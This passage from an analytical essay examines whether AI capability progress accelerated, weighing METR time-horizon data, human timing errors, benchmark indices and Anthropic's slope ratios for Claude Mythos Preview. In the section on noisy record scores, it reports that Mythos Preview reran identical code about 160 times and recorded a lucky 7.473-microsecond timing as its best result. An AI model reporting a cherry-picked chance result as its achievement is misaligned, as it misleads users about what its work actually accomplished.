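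Nobody has found inflation that large across the index. Ho and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 0.12 units, between benchmarks with and without developer-reported results, though leaked answers could affect both groups. Errors in answer keys would mostly make progress look slower, because they limit the highest possible score, which holds back the newest and strongest models the most.

Joining benchmarks into a shared scale therefore leaves most of the 2024 speed-up in place. The slope still rises by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.95, although the high false-alarm rate makes the exact factor uncertain. Epoch AI's later study also found a faster pace on the ECI. Joining can't rule out Lewis's explanation, because a scale built from benchmarks that give extra weight to reasoning also gives it extra weight.

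## Task time horizons: the tasks, the human timings and the hardest items

METR's time horizon measures tasks from one second to 30 hours in a single unit, the working time of a skilled person, so it doesn't need benchmarks joined in this way. Its accuracy depends on which tasks METR chose and how well it knows how long they take people. If METR records a task as taking 16 hours when it takes eight, the time horizons of models that solve it can appear up to twice as long as they are.

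### The tasks and the people METR timed

The tasks in Kwa and colleagues' March 2025 paper came from three collections. METR kept all three in version 1.1, released in January 2026.

| Collection | Content | Human time | Tasks in 2025 paper | Tasks in version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWAA | Single steps in software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | Software engineering tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
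| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 8 hours or more | 7 | 5 |

Each task comes with instructions and a program that marks the answer as pass or fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task of about eight hours, which is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, and one of about 30 hours, which is to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot.

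Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR discards the failed attempts and averages the times of the successful ones with a geometric mean, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For example, times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an ordinary average of 3.7. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate.

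In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin collects the details of the HCAST timings. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them $50–100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. They made 563 attempts, and Kwa and colleagues used 286 of the successful ones, about three per task.

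The AI models usually attempt each task eight times. When METR fits a model's success curve, it gives less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months, or 212 days, using models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR recalculated it with the 2025 models included, on both the old and the new tasks.

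| Task set | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old (170 tasks) | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Version 1.1 (228 tasks) | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

People who say that the doubling time fell from seven months to about four are comparing 212 days with 131. In doublings a year, that is a rise from 1.72 to 2.79. The new models account for only 0.14 of the increase. Starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019 adds 0.35, and changing the tasks adds 0.58, which is more than half. (The last figure also includes the effect of retesting fewer models, and of new testing software that METR found made little difference.)

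The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering its early end and raising its recent end. The original GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Between those two models alone, the doubling time dropped from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

The new tasks made progress look faster both since 2023 and since 2024, but they barely changed the speed-up between the two periods. The pace since 2024 was 1.52 times the pace since 2023 on the old tasks and 1.48 times on the new ones.

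Comparisons with the years before 2023 are less reliable. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so its long-term trend combines old values for those models with new values for later ones. GPT-4's time horizon fell by about 0.6 of a doubling on the new tasks. Lowering GPT-4's value but not the earlier ones makes the trend flatter before GPT-4 and steeper after it, which would exaggerate a speed-up if the older models would also have scored lower on the new tasks.

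The latest figure, 3.6 months or about 110 days, comes from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because both the tasks and the models had changed, we can't tell from the two headline figures how much each contributed to the fall from January's 131 days for models since 2023. Nor can we conclude from them that progress sped up again after 2025, because 110 days is longer than January's figure of 89 days for models since 2024.

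### Errors that move every horizon

Many of the choices made in measuring human times change the horizons but not the doubling time. In its January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR estimates that different conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, using ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer, and timing top engineers at AI companies would make them shorter.

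ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. ErnestScribbler also measured the uncertainty in the horizons themselves. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from two or three people or from an estimate. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

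A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

Witkin cites evidence of a much larger error. When METR compared its own engineers with contractors on problems from METR's own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. If an AI model completes a task that takes a newcomer five hours, someone who knows the code might therefore need less than an hour for the same task. Witkin also objects that the contractors earned more by working slowly, since they were paid by the hour and only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus.

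These are good reasons to distrust the claim that a model can do "five hours of human work", but weaker reasons to distrust the pace of progress. If every task took a tenth as long as estimated, forecasts based on the trend would be 3.3 doublings too early, or about two years at the old pace and one year at the new one, but the slope would be the same. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't the same for short tasks and long ones.

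### Errors that grow with task length

METR argues that even an error of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. If METR overstated longer tasks by gradually more, up to a factor of two for the longest, one of those 13 doublings would not be real. The true doubling time would then be about 7.6 months instead of a measured 7.

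The same error distorts the trend more if it is mostly in the longest tasks, because they mainly affect the horizons of the newest models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the measured horizon rose from 59 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months. If Opus 4.6's real horizon was six hours, the doubling time was 4.6 months. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 and estimated the other times. In its limitations note, METR credits Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, with pointing out that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

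It isn't obvious which way such errors go. Witkin expects the human times for long tasks to be too high, because expertise can save hours on a long task but only seconds on a short one. If so, timing more specialists would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler describes a bias that would instead make progress look slower than it is, but couldn't test it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. If the people timed on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on 15-minute tasks, a task that would take the second group 16 hours would be recorded as taking eight. Going from 15 minutes to 16 hours takes six doublings, but METR would count only five, so a measured doubling time of 4.2 months should be 3.5. Discarding failed attempts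 may add to this bias, since the people who succeed at a hard task are likely to be the stronger ones.

Reading time also makes progress look slower. Witkin quotes METR's finding, from 50 recordings, that contractors spent 25–75% of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This does inflate the human times, as Witkin argues, but it inflates the times for short tasks proportionally more. If a 10-minute task and an eight-hour task each include five minutes of reading, removing it raises the ratio between them from 48 to 95, which adds about one doubling.

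Random errors in the timings are more likely to create a false acceleration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, METR will tend to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it recorded as longest.

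METR tried to remove the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, recording how much each horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but changed little for models before Claude Opus 4.5. An error concentrated in the latest models could make progress look faster than it is. The correction is very uncertain, however, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

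A mistake in METR's fitting procedure also exaggerated the trend. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included a penalty that made the success curves too flat, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. An error of that size can substantially distort a trend measured over a few months, though it has little effect on one measured over six years.

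### The hardest tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models usually fail. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even version 1.1 as nearly saturated.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. After the March correction, the estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

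The interval is so wide partly because the success curve is flat. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Together with its 50% horizon, that implies a slope (β) of about 0.6, compared with about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On that curve the model would still solve about 37% of 30-hour tasks, the longest that METR had. A flatter curve also makes the horizon more sensitive to small errors in the success rate. Raising the success rate at one length from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by 1.5 when β is 1, but doubles it when β is 0.6.

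Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. If attempts were independent, as METR's fit assumes, the figure would be about 60%. The eighth attempt at a task therefore adds little information, and METR needs more long tasks instead. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

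Removing the public tasks produced a change of about that size. The instructions and solutions of 34 tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left these out, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, as the scores on four of its tasks show.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
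| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solving coding-contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The model seems particularly good at this type of optimisation problem. The improvement may well be real, but a few tasks made the horizon change by a very large amount. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 293 minutes. With all the tasks included, the horizon's doubling time between the two models is 1.9 months. With only the private tasks, and assuming that Opus 4.5 stays near 293 minutes, it is about 4.5 months, close to the trend since 2023.

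Near the ceiling of METR's tasks, the horizon estimates spread out and probably erred upwards, whereas the best models' scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together at the ceiling and hide progress. METR tried many reasonable alternatives to its standard analysis, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. One alternative, which gave every model the same β, predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other version. It gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

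Adding longer tasks reduces the uncertainty. The upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks to 2.3 times on version 1.1. But timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

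### Success half the time and success four times in five

Although Kwa and colleagues got almost the same doubling time at 80% success as at 50%, the 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly since. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew roughly fivefold, from about 15 to 70 minutes, doubling every 5.4 months. The comparison is rough, because the 15-minute figure comes from the old tasks and the old fitting procedure. If it holds, models became able to solve long tasks some of the time faster than they became able to solve them reliably.

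But much of the gap may come from a few failures on easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon rose to over two hours and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original figures to these edited ones, both horizons doubled about every four months.

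The trends in the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent evidence, since METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The exponential trend is less fragile because, as a reply under *How to game the METR plot* points out, it also appears with many other success curves.

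*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues against using a fixed success rate, which it says probably leads METR to understate the pace of progress. People, like models, tend to fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring 50% success at every length sets a higher standard, relative to people, for long tasks than for short ones. The post instead compares models with people, and its estimate of when models would match them moved from early to late 2026 when it used a stronger human baseline. This comparison may be a better way to forecast when AI will reach human level, but it doesn't show whether the trend changed slope.

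### Tasks unlike ordinary work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. They are scored automatically, involve no other people, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that change little unless the model acts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged all this and rated the tasks for messiness. No model in their paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result.

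METR agrees that horizons don't carry over directly to other work. Its limitations note reports similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. It also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Human time may not even predict how difficult a task is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and the models' success rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak relationships between human time and success for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

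All of this limits what the horizon means, but unrealistic tasks can still produce a consistent trend. One reader of Witkin's essay argued that the graph is interesting for its straight line, and perhaps its recent steepening, and that the hours on the axis hardly matter. Another cited METR's finding of similar trends in other fields. Witkin replied in a comment published by Transformer that those trends share the same faults: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard on all of them. This is a fair objection to counting those trends as independent confirmation, but it doesn't identify an error that began to grow in 2024.

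The choice of tasks could make progress look faster than it is. METR says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. If its designers overlook long tasks that will stay out of reach, each new set of tasks will favour the next models. METR tries to make tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that this selection bias is possible.

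Leaked answers are a less likely explanation. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to METR's contamination ratings and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. If memorised answers had driven the trend, dropping the public tasks should have greatly lowered many models' horizons. When METR checked this, only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop in its 50% horizon.

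### How much of the speed-up these errors could explain

Hourly pay, averaging rules and unfamiliar code mainly affect how long the measured horizons are. Changing the mix of tasks affected how fast they appear to grow, and accounts for more than half of the fall in doubling time from seven months to about four. Errors in the longest tasks most threaten the claim of acceleration, especially for models close to the longest horizons the tasks can measure.

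METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes when it uses only private tasks and adjusts for noisy task lengths. The table shows how this estimate affects the trend, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes in February 2025 and the best public models at 27 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time, February 2025 to February 2026 | Doubling time, February to November 2026 |
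| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 3.3 months | 7.7 months |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |

The first row looks like a burst of progress followed by a return to the old pace, and the second looks like a further speed-up in 2026. Each row uses two end points from different sets of tasks, so neither is a proper estimate of the trend. But they differ enough to show that the time horizon can't establish whether progress sped up again after late 2025. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion after fitting four trend shapes to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts disagreed strongly.

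Forecasters faced the same problem. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After METR published its 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative, but warned against taking the result literally. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

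From February 2025 to November 2026, the horizon doubled every 4.4 months on average, compared with every seven months previously. This average doesn't depend on Opus 4.6. At the old pace, the horizon would have reached only about eight hours by November 2026. Errors in task length could explain the whole difference only if METR had overstated the lengths of its new tasks by a factor of about 3.4, relative to the tasks on which it measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Errors of that size are plausible for single tasks that nobody has timed, but most of them would have to be in the same direction.

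## Which models are compared, and from which date

The average of one doubling every 4.4 months is based on two end points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the best public models of November 2026. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 removes a doubtful score, but it also makes the average depend entirely on the two remaining scores. An estimate of a *speed-up* is more sensitive to the choice of models and dates than an estimate of the pace, because it needs a starting model, a final model and a date between them when the pace may have changed.

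An error in a model's score distorts a comparison of early and late progress most when that model marks the end of the early period and the start of the late one. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have true scores of 100, 110 and 120. If the middle model's measured score is two points too low, the yearly gains become 8 and 12, and progress seems to have become 1.5 times as fast. If the first model's score is two points too low instead, the gains are 12 and 10, and progress seems to have slowed. Measuring recent progress from a model with a disappointing score therefore exaggerates a speed-up in two ways, because the low score both shrinks the earlier gain and enlarges the later one.

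Choosing the date after seeing the data has a similar effect. Suppose a company's models gain 5, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 points in successive half-years. With a breakpoint after the first, third or fifth half-year, the average gain is 5 points on both sides. With a breakpoint after the fourth, the average is 4.5 points before and 6 after, so progress appears to speed up by a factor of 1.33. Anyone looking at the chart would be tempted to choose that breakpoint, because it comes just before the biggest gain, and a program that searches for the best-fitting breakpoint can choose it too. This helps to explain why Ho and colleagues' breakpoint test so often detected a speed-up in simulated data that had none.

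### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Models may also take the same test under different conditions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The models in the 2025 paper answered without help, while Fable 5.2 had tools such as web search.

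OpenAI's Deep Research, which could browse the web and run code, is a fairer starting point. In February 2025, only weeks after the paper, OpenAI reported that it scored 26.6%. From that score to Fable 5.2's, the gain is 48 percentage points instead of 66. In log-odds, which account for the floor and ceiling on scores, the gain between these two systems with tools is 2.1 units, about 60% of the full 3.5-unit gain.

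That is still a huge gain for 21 months, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched. The tools have improved, and a model that searches the web might find leaked answers. (Anthropic uses a blocklist for the exam and prints it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.) The 68% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored in October 2026 can't extend the line, because Artificial Analysis measured it on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions.

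Two scores can't show acceleration. A longer series could falsely show it if it used scores without tools for the early models and scores with tools for the later ones. Switching from the paper's best score to Deep Research's adds 1.4 units at once, and part of that increase came from the tools.

The software around a model can matter as much as web access. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up a piece of low-level code and reports each model's best result.

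| Model | Software setup | Best speed-up of the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times |

On the standard setup, Mythos Preview doubled the result of Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had done worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The improvement over Opus 4.5 was 58%. Mythos Preview was slightly behind Opus 4.6 on the experimental setup. Unequal conditions can also arise by accident. Anthropic discovered that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text when they had room for a million, and reran the tests of Opus 4.6 to see whether its scores changed.

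### The best of many noisy results

A frontier consists of record scores, which are partly due to luck. If several models are equally capable and each measured score contains random error, the highest score tends to be further above their true ability the more models there are.

| Equal models tested | Average excess of the highest score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
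| 80 | 3.6 points |

Going from 5 models to 20 raises the record by about one point, even though no model has improved. (The calculation assumes normally distributed errors that are independent of each other. An error that all the models share moves every score together and doesn't help any of them set a record.)

This effect is too small to explain the 2024 bend in the ECI. The change from 6 to 14 points a year adds eight points every year, while a fourfold increase in the number of models adds about one point, once. Adding another point would take a further increase of more than fourfold. Real models also differ in ability, so only those close to the record have much chance of breaking it by luck. The effect is more serious over short periods, because a lucky point gained in two months looks like an extra six points a year.

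Real errors may be larger than 1.5 points. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3 on the ECI, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. The next two non-reasoning models to set records raised the top score by only 0.9 points and then by another 0.6. For one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, the range extends 11 points below the score but less than two above it. We would expect a lopsided range like this if luck helped set the record, though it could have other causes.

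The same selection can happen within a single model. For its own index, the AECI, Anthropic tests each model at several effort levels and keeps the highest-scoring configuration. If newer models come with more settings, they get more chances at a high score. Mythos Preview once made this kind of selection from its own timing results, after a user asked it to make some code run faster. When it had finished, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. The typical time stayed near 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded 7.473, a result reached by chance, as its new best.

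### The slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview

All of these choices arose when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company offered the model only to selected partners, for cyberdefence, and reported that its own capability trend had bent upwards. To measure the bend, Anthropic calculated a slope ratio for its record-setting models, much as Ho and colleagues had done for the industry. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and the resulting ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

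With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The early slopes are nearly identical, so almost the whole disagreement is about the later one, and the later one depends heavily on a single model. A rough formula for the ratio is

R = 1 + s/(m·T)

where s is the number of points by which the newest model beats the old trend, m is the old slope in points a year, and T is the time in years from the breakpoint to the newest model. A surprise of fixed size gives a bigger ratio the less time there is to spread it over.

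Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, gives figures for s and m. It puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year.

| Breakpoint | Time before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 days | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 days | 2.2 |
| A year earlier | 365 days | 1.4 |

The formula ignores the models in between, so it doesn't reproduce Anthropic's fits exactly, but it reproduces most of the spread in the ratios while holding the score fixed. The short comparison is also more sensitive to an error in the score. If Mythos Preview's score were two points too high, correcting it would lower the ratio for the 61-day window from 3.6 to 2.7, but the one-year ratio only from 1.4 to 1.3.

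An error of two points is quite possible. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's data were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely, and the company described the error bars as quite large. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable set could have made the model look stronger or weaker. One good check against reading too much into the latest point was to refit the index at each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new.

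Opus 4.7 was the first test of whether the faster pace would continue, and it scored only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This result didn't affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic fits its lines only to models that set a record, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. An ordinary model released after a jump therefore can't pull the trend back down. If Anthropic had released the two models in the opposite order, Opus 4.7 would probably have counted as a record and pulled the later line down.

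Comparing Mythos with Opus also means comparing models of different sizes. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the Opus models, which suggests it was about five times larger. In April, a comparison of only Opus models showed no bend in the trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos's lead were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat.

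### How the same score could be on trend

Outside estimates that put Mythos *on* the public ECI trend seem to contradict Anthropic's result. Todd guessed that a different mix of tasks explained the discrepancy. A commenter on the review offered a simpler explanation, that both charts used Anthropic's own scores for its models and the writer Ramez Naam had only converted them to the public scale to compare them with those of OpenAI and Google models.

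The two charts therefore differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos with. Anthropic's earlier models had trailed the industry's frontier. A model that catches up can be far above its own company's trend and still be on the industry's, so both descriptions can be right. The public version adds no independent measurement of Mythos because it starts from the same scores.

According to Todd, Anthropic also made an error in the conversion by giving the reference score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. The October version scores 134.3 on the public index. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale stretched 15.7 public points to 20, an increase of 27%. A model ten points above GPT-5 on Anthropic's scale would then be about eight points above it on the public index.

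Such a stretch doesn't change the slope ratio, because it affects the early and late slopes equally, but it matters when someone places Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's chart. Todd had heard that Naam's conversion corrected only part of the error, so the estimate for Mythos, about 161, was probably a little too high. Correcting the rest would bring Mythos even closer to the industry's trend.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

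By the autumn, Anthropic had built several more models, and METR could examine a longer record. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and published their assessment on 5 November 2026.

On the AECI, METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That earlier period is longer than the twelve months in Cotra's summary. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's overall judgment was also "around twice", but that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

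When METR varied its methods, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. This wider range is a better guide than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. The choice of models alone changes the estimate considerably, as METR's figures and some alternatives by dprkay show.

| Models and method | Later pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
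| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, with the latest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without them | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| The same, with the slope changing ten weeks after the jump | 1.69 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. First, Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep. This is again the problem of a weak starting model, and METR also lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. Second, Anthropic's rivals may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks. Their scores would then have inflated the industry's earlier trend, making 1.4 too low.

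A third possibility is that the companies sped up at different times, as nostalgebraist argues. OpenAI sped up in 2024, early in METR's baseline period, so the industry's baseline already included much of a speed-up. If the recent slope is the same in both versions, the industry's earlier slope must have been about 36% steeper than Anthropic's (1.9/1.4 ≈ 1.36). Both ratios would then be correct, but 1.4 would be the relevant one for whether AI in general sped up after October 2025.

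The published evidence is also selective, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR adds that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of what they saw. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

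### Counting models that nobody outside can use

Mowshowitz's argument against a single jump at Mythos relies on Anthropic's unreleased models, so its strength depends largely on whether those models belong in the comparison.

The case for including unreleased models is strong. Companies decide when to release a model largely for reasons other than its capability, but Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general use because of its abilities. If companies withhold their best models for longer than they used to, a trend based on public releases will understate recent progress.

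Including unreleased models in only the recent part of a trend can exaggerate recent progress. Suppose a company's internal models always score five points higher than its public ones. Including them throughout raises the whole line without changing its slope. Including them only in the last year adds a spurious five points to that year's gain. Anthropic's trend includes recent unreleased models, so a fair comparison would have to include earlier unreleased ones too.

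Dates create the same difficulty. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Dating the older models by release and the newest by first internal use would make a year's progress appear to have taken ten and a half months, which raises the apparent pace by 13%. The distortion is much larger over a short window. If Mythos Preview is dated by first internal use and Opus 4.6 by public release, they are 19 days apart, and the rough formula gives a slope ratio of about 9.

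METR's chart doesn't seem to contain an error that large. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If a gap of that size affected only the end of the last year, removing it would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.8. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is a little larger, but it is also small compared with the rest of the uncertainty.

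The late-2025 bend doesn't depend on unreleased models. nostalgebraist finds it in Anthropic's scores on the ordinary ECI, which excludes both those models and Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Adding unreleased models probably corrects more bias than it introduces when measuring how fast Anthropic's best systems are improving, but a measure of the public frontier should leave them out.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

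Google DeepMind also keeps an internal capability index, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) describes the company's report that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. The index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI by then wrote most of the company's production code.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, and didn't treat it as evidence of a faster pace. Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April, when one model scored well above a long straight trend line. It reported slope ratios of up to 4.3 for the bend, but credited the gains to advances by human researchers. Some of the contrast between the two companies may therefore come from how each describes an outlier.

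The steady index is still evidence against the idea that the whole industry sped up in 2026, and it fits the lower figure that METR obtained when it included other developers' models. But a steady trend is open to the same objections as an accelerating one. An index becomes less sensitive as scores approach the maximum on its benchmarks, and a late-2026 model has little influence on a trend that began years earlier. The record also ended in October. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The index would have to include those later models before it could confirm or contradict this.

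Comparing the companies properly would require running one procedure on both sets of models, with the same benchmarks, breakpoint and rule for outliers, rather than comparing the conclusions each company drew from its own index.

### Rules set in advance

Fixing the rules before the results come in removes much of the freedom to choose. Anthropic has done this in part. According to Cotra, its July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold that applies when capabilities progress, observed or expected, is twice as fast as "the fastest sustained rate" before AI contributed much to the research. Using the *fastest* earlier rate prevents a slow period from serving as the baseline. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate is close to it, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two.

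Anthropic's April estimates amounted to forecasts, so they allow another kind of rough test. If the old trend had continued, the company's best score would have risen by about 8 points between Mythos Preview and late October. The trend line with a break at Opus 4.5 implied a rise of about 16 points, and the one with a break at Opus 4.6 implied 37. With half a year of new models, METR estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year, almost exactly the 28.8 of the line with a break at Opus 4.5. The steepest estimate was too high, and the expectation that Mythos would prove a fluke was also wrong.

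The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both estimates include Mythos Preview and METR's also uses unreleased models. But the speed-up remains without Mythos. The line dprkay drew through Anthropic's other recent models was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year. Some of this may be smaller models catching up, because Anthropic can train them on the larger model's output. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may also have been trained with less compute than the trend suggests, which would make them a weak starting point. dprkay also warns that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

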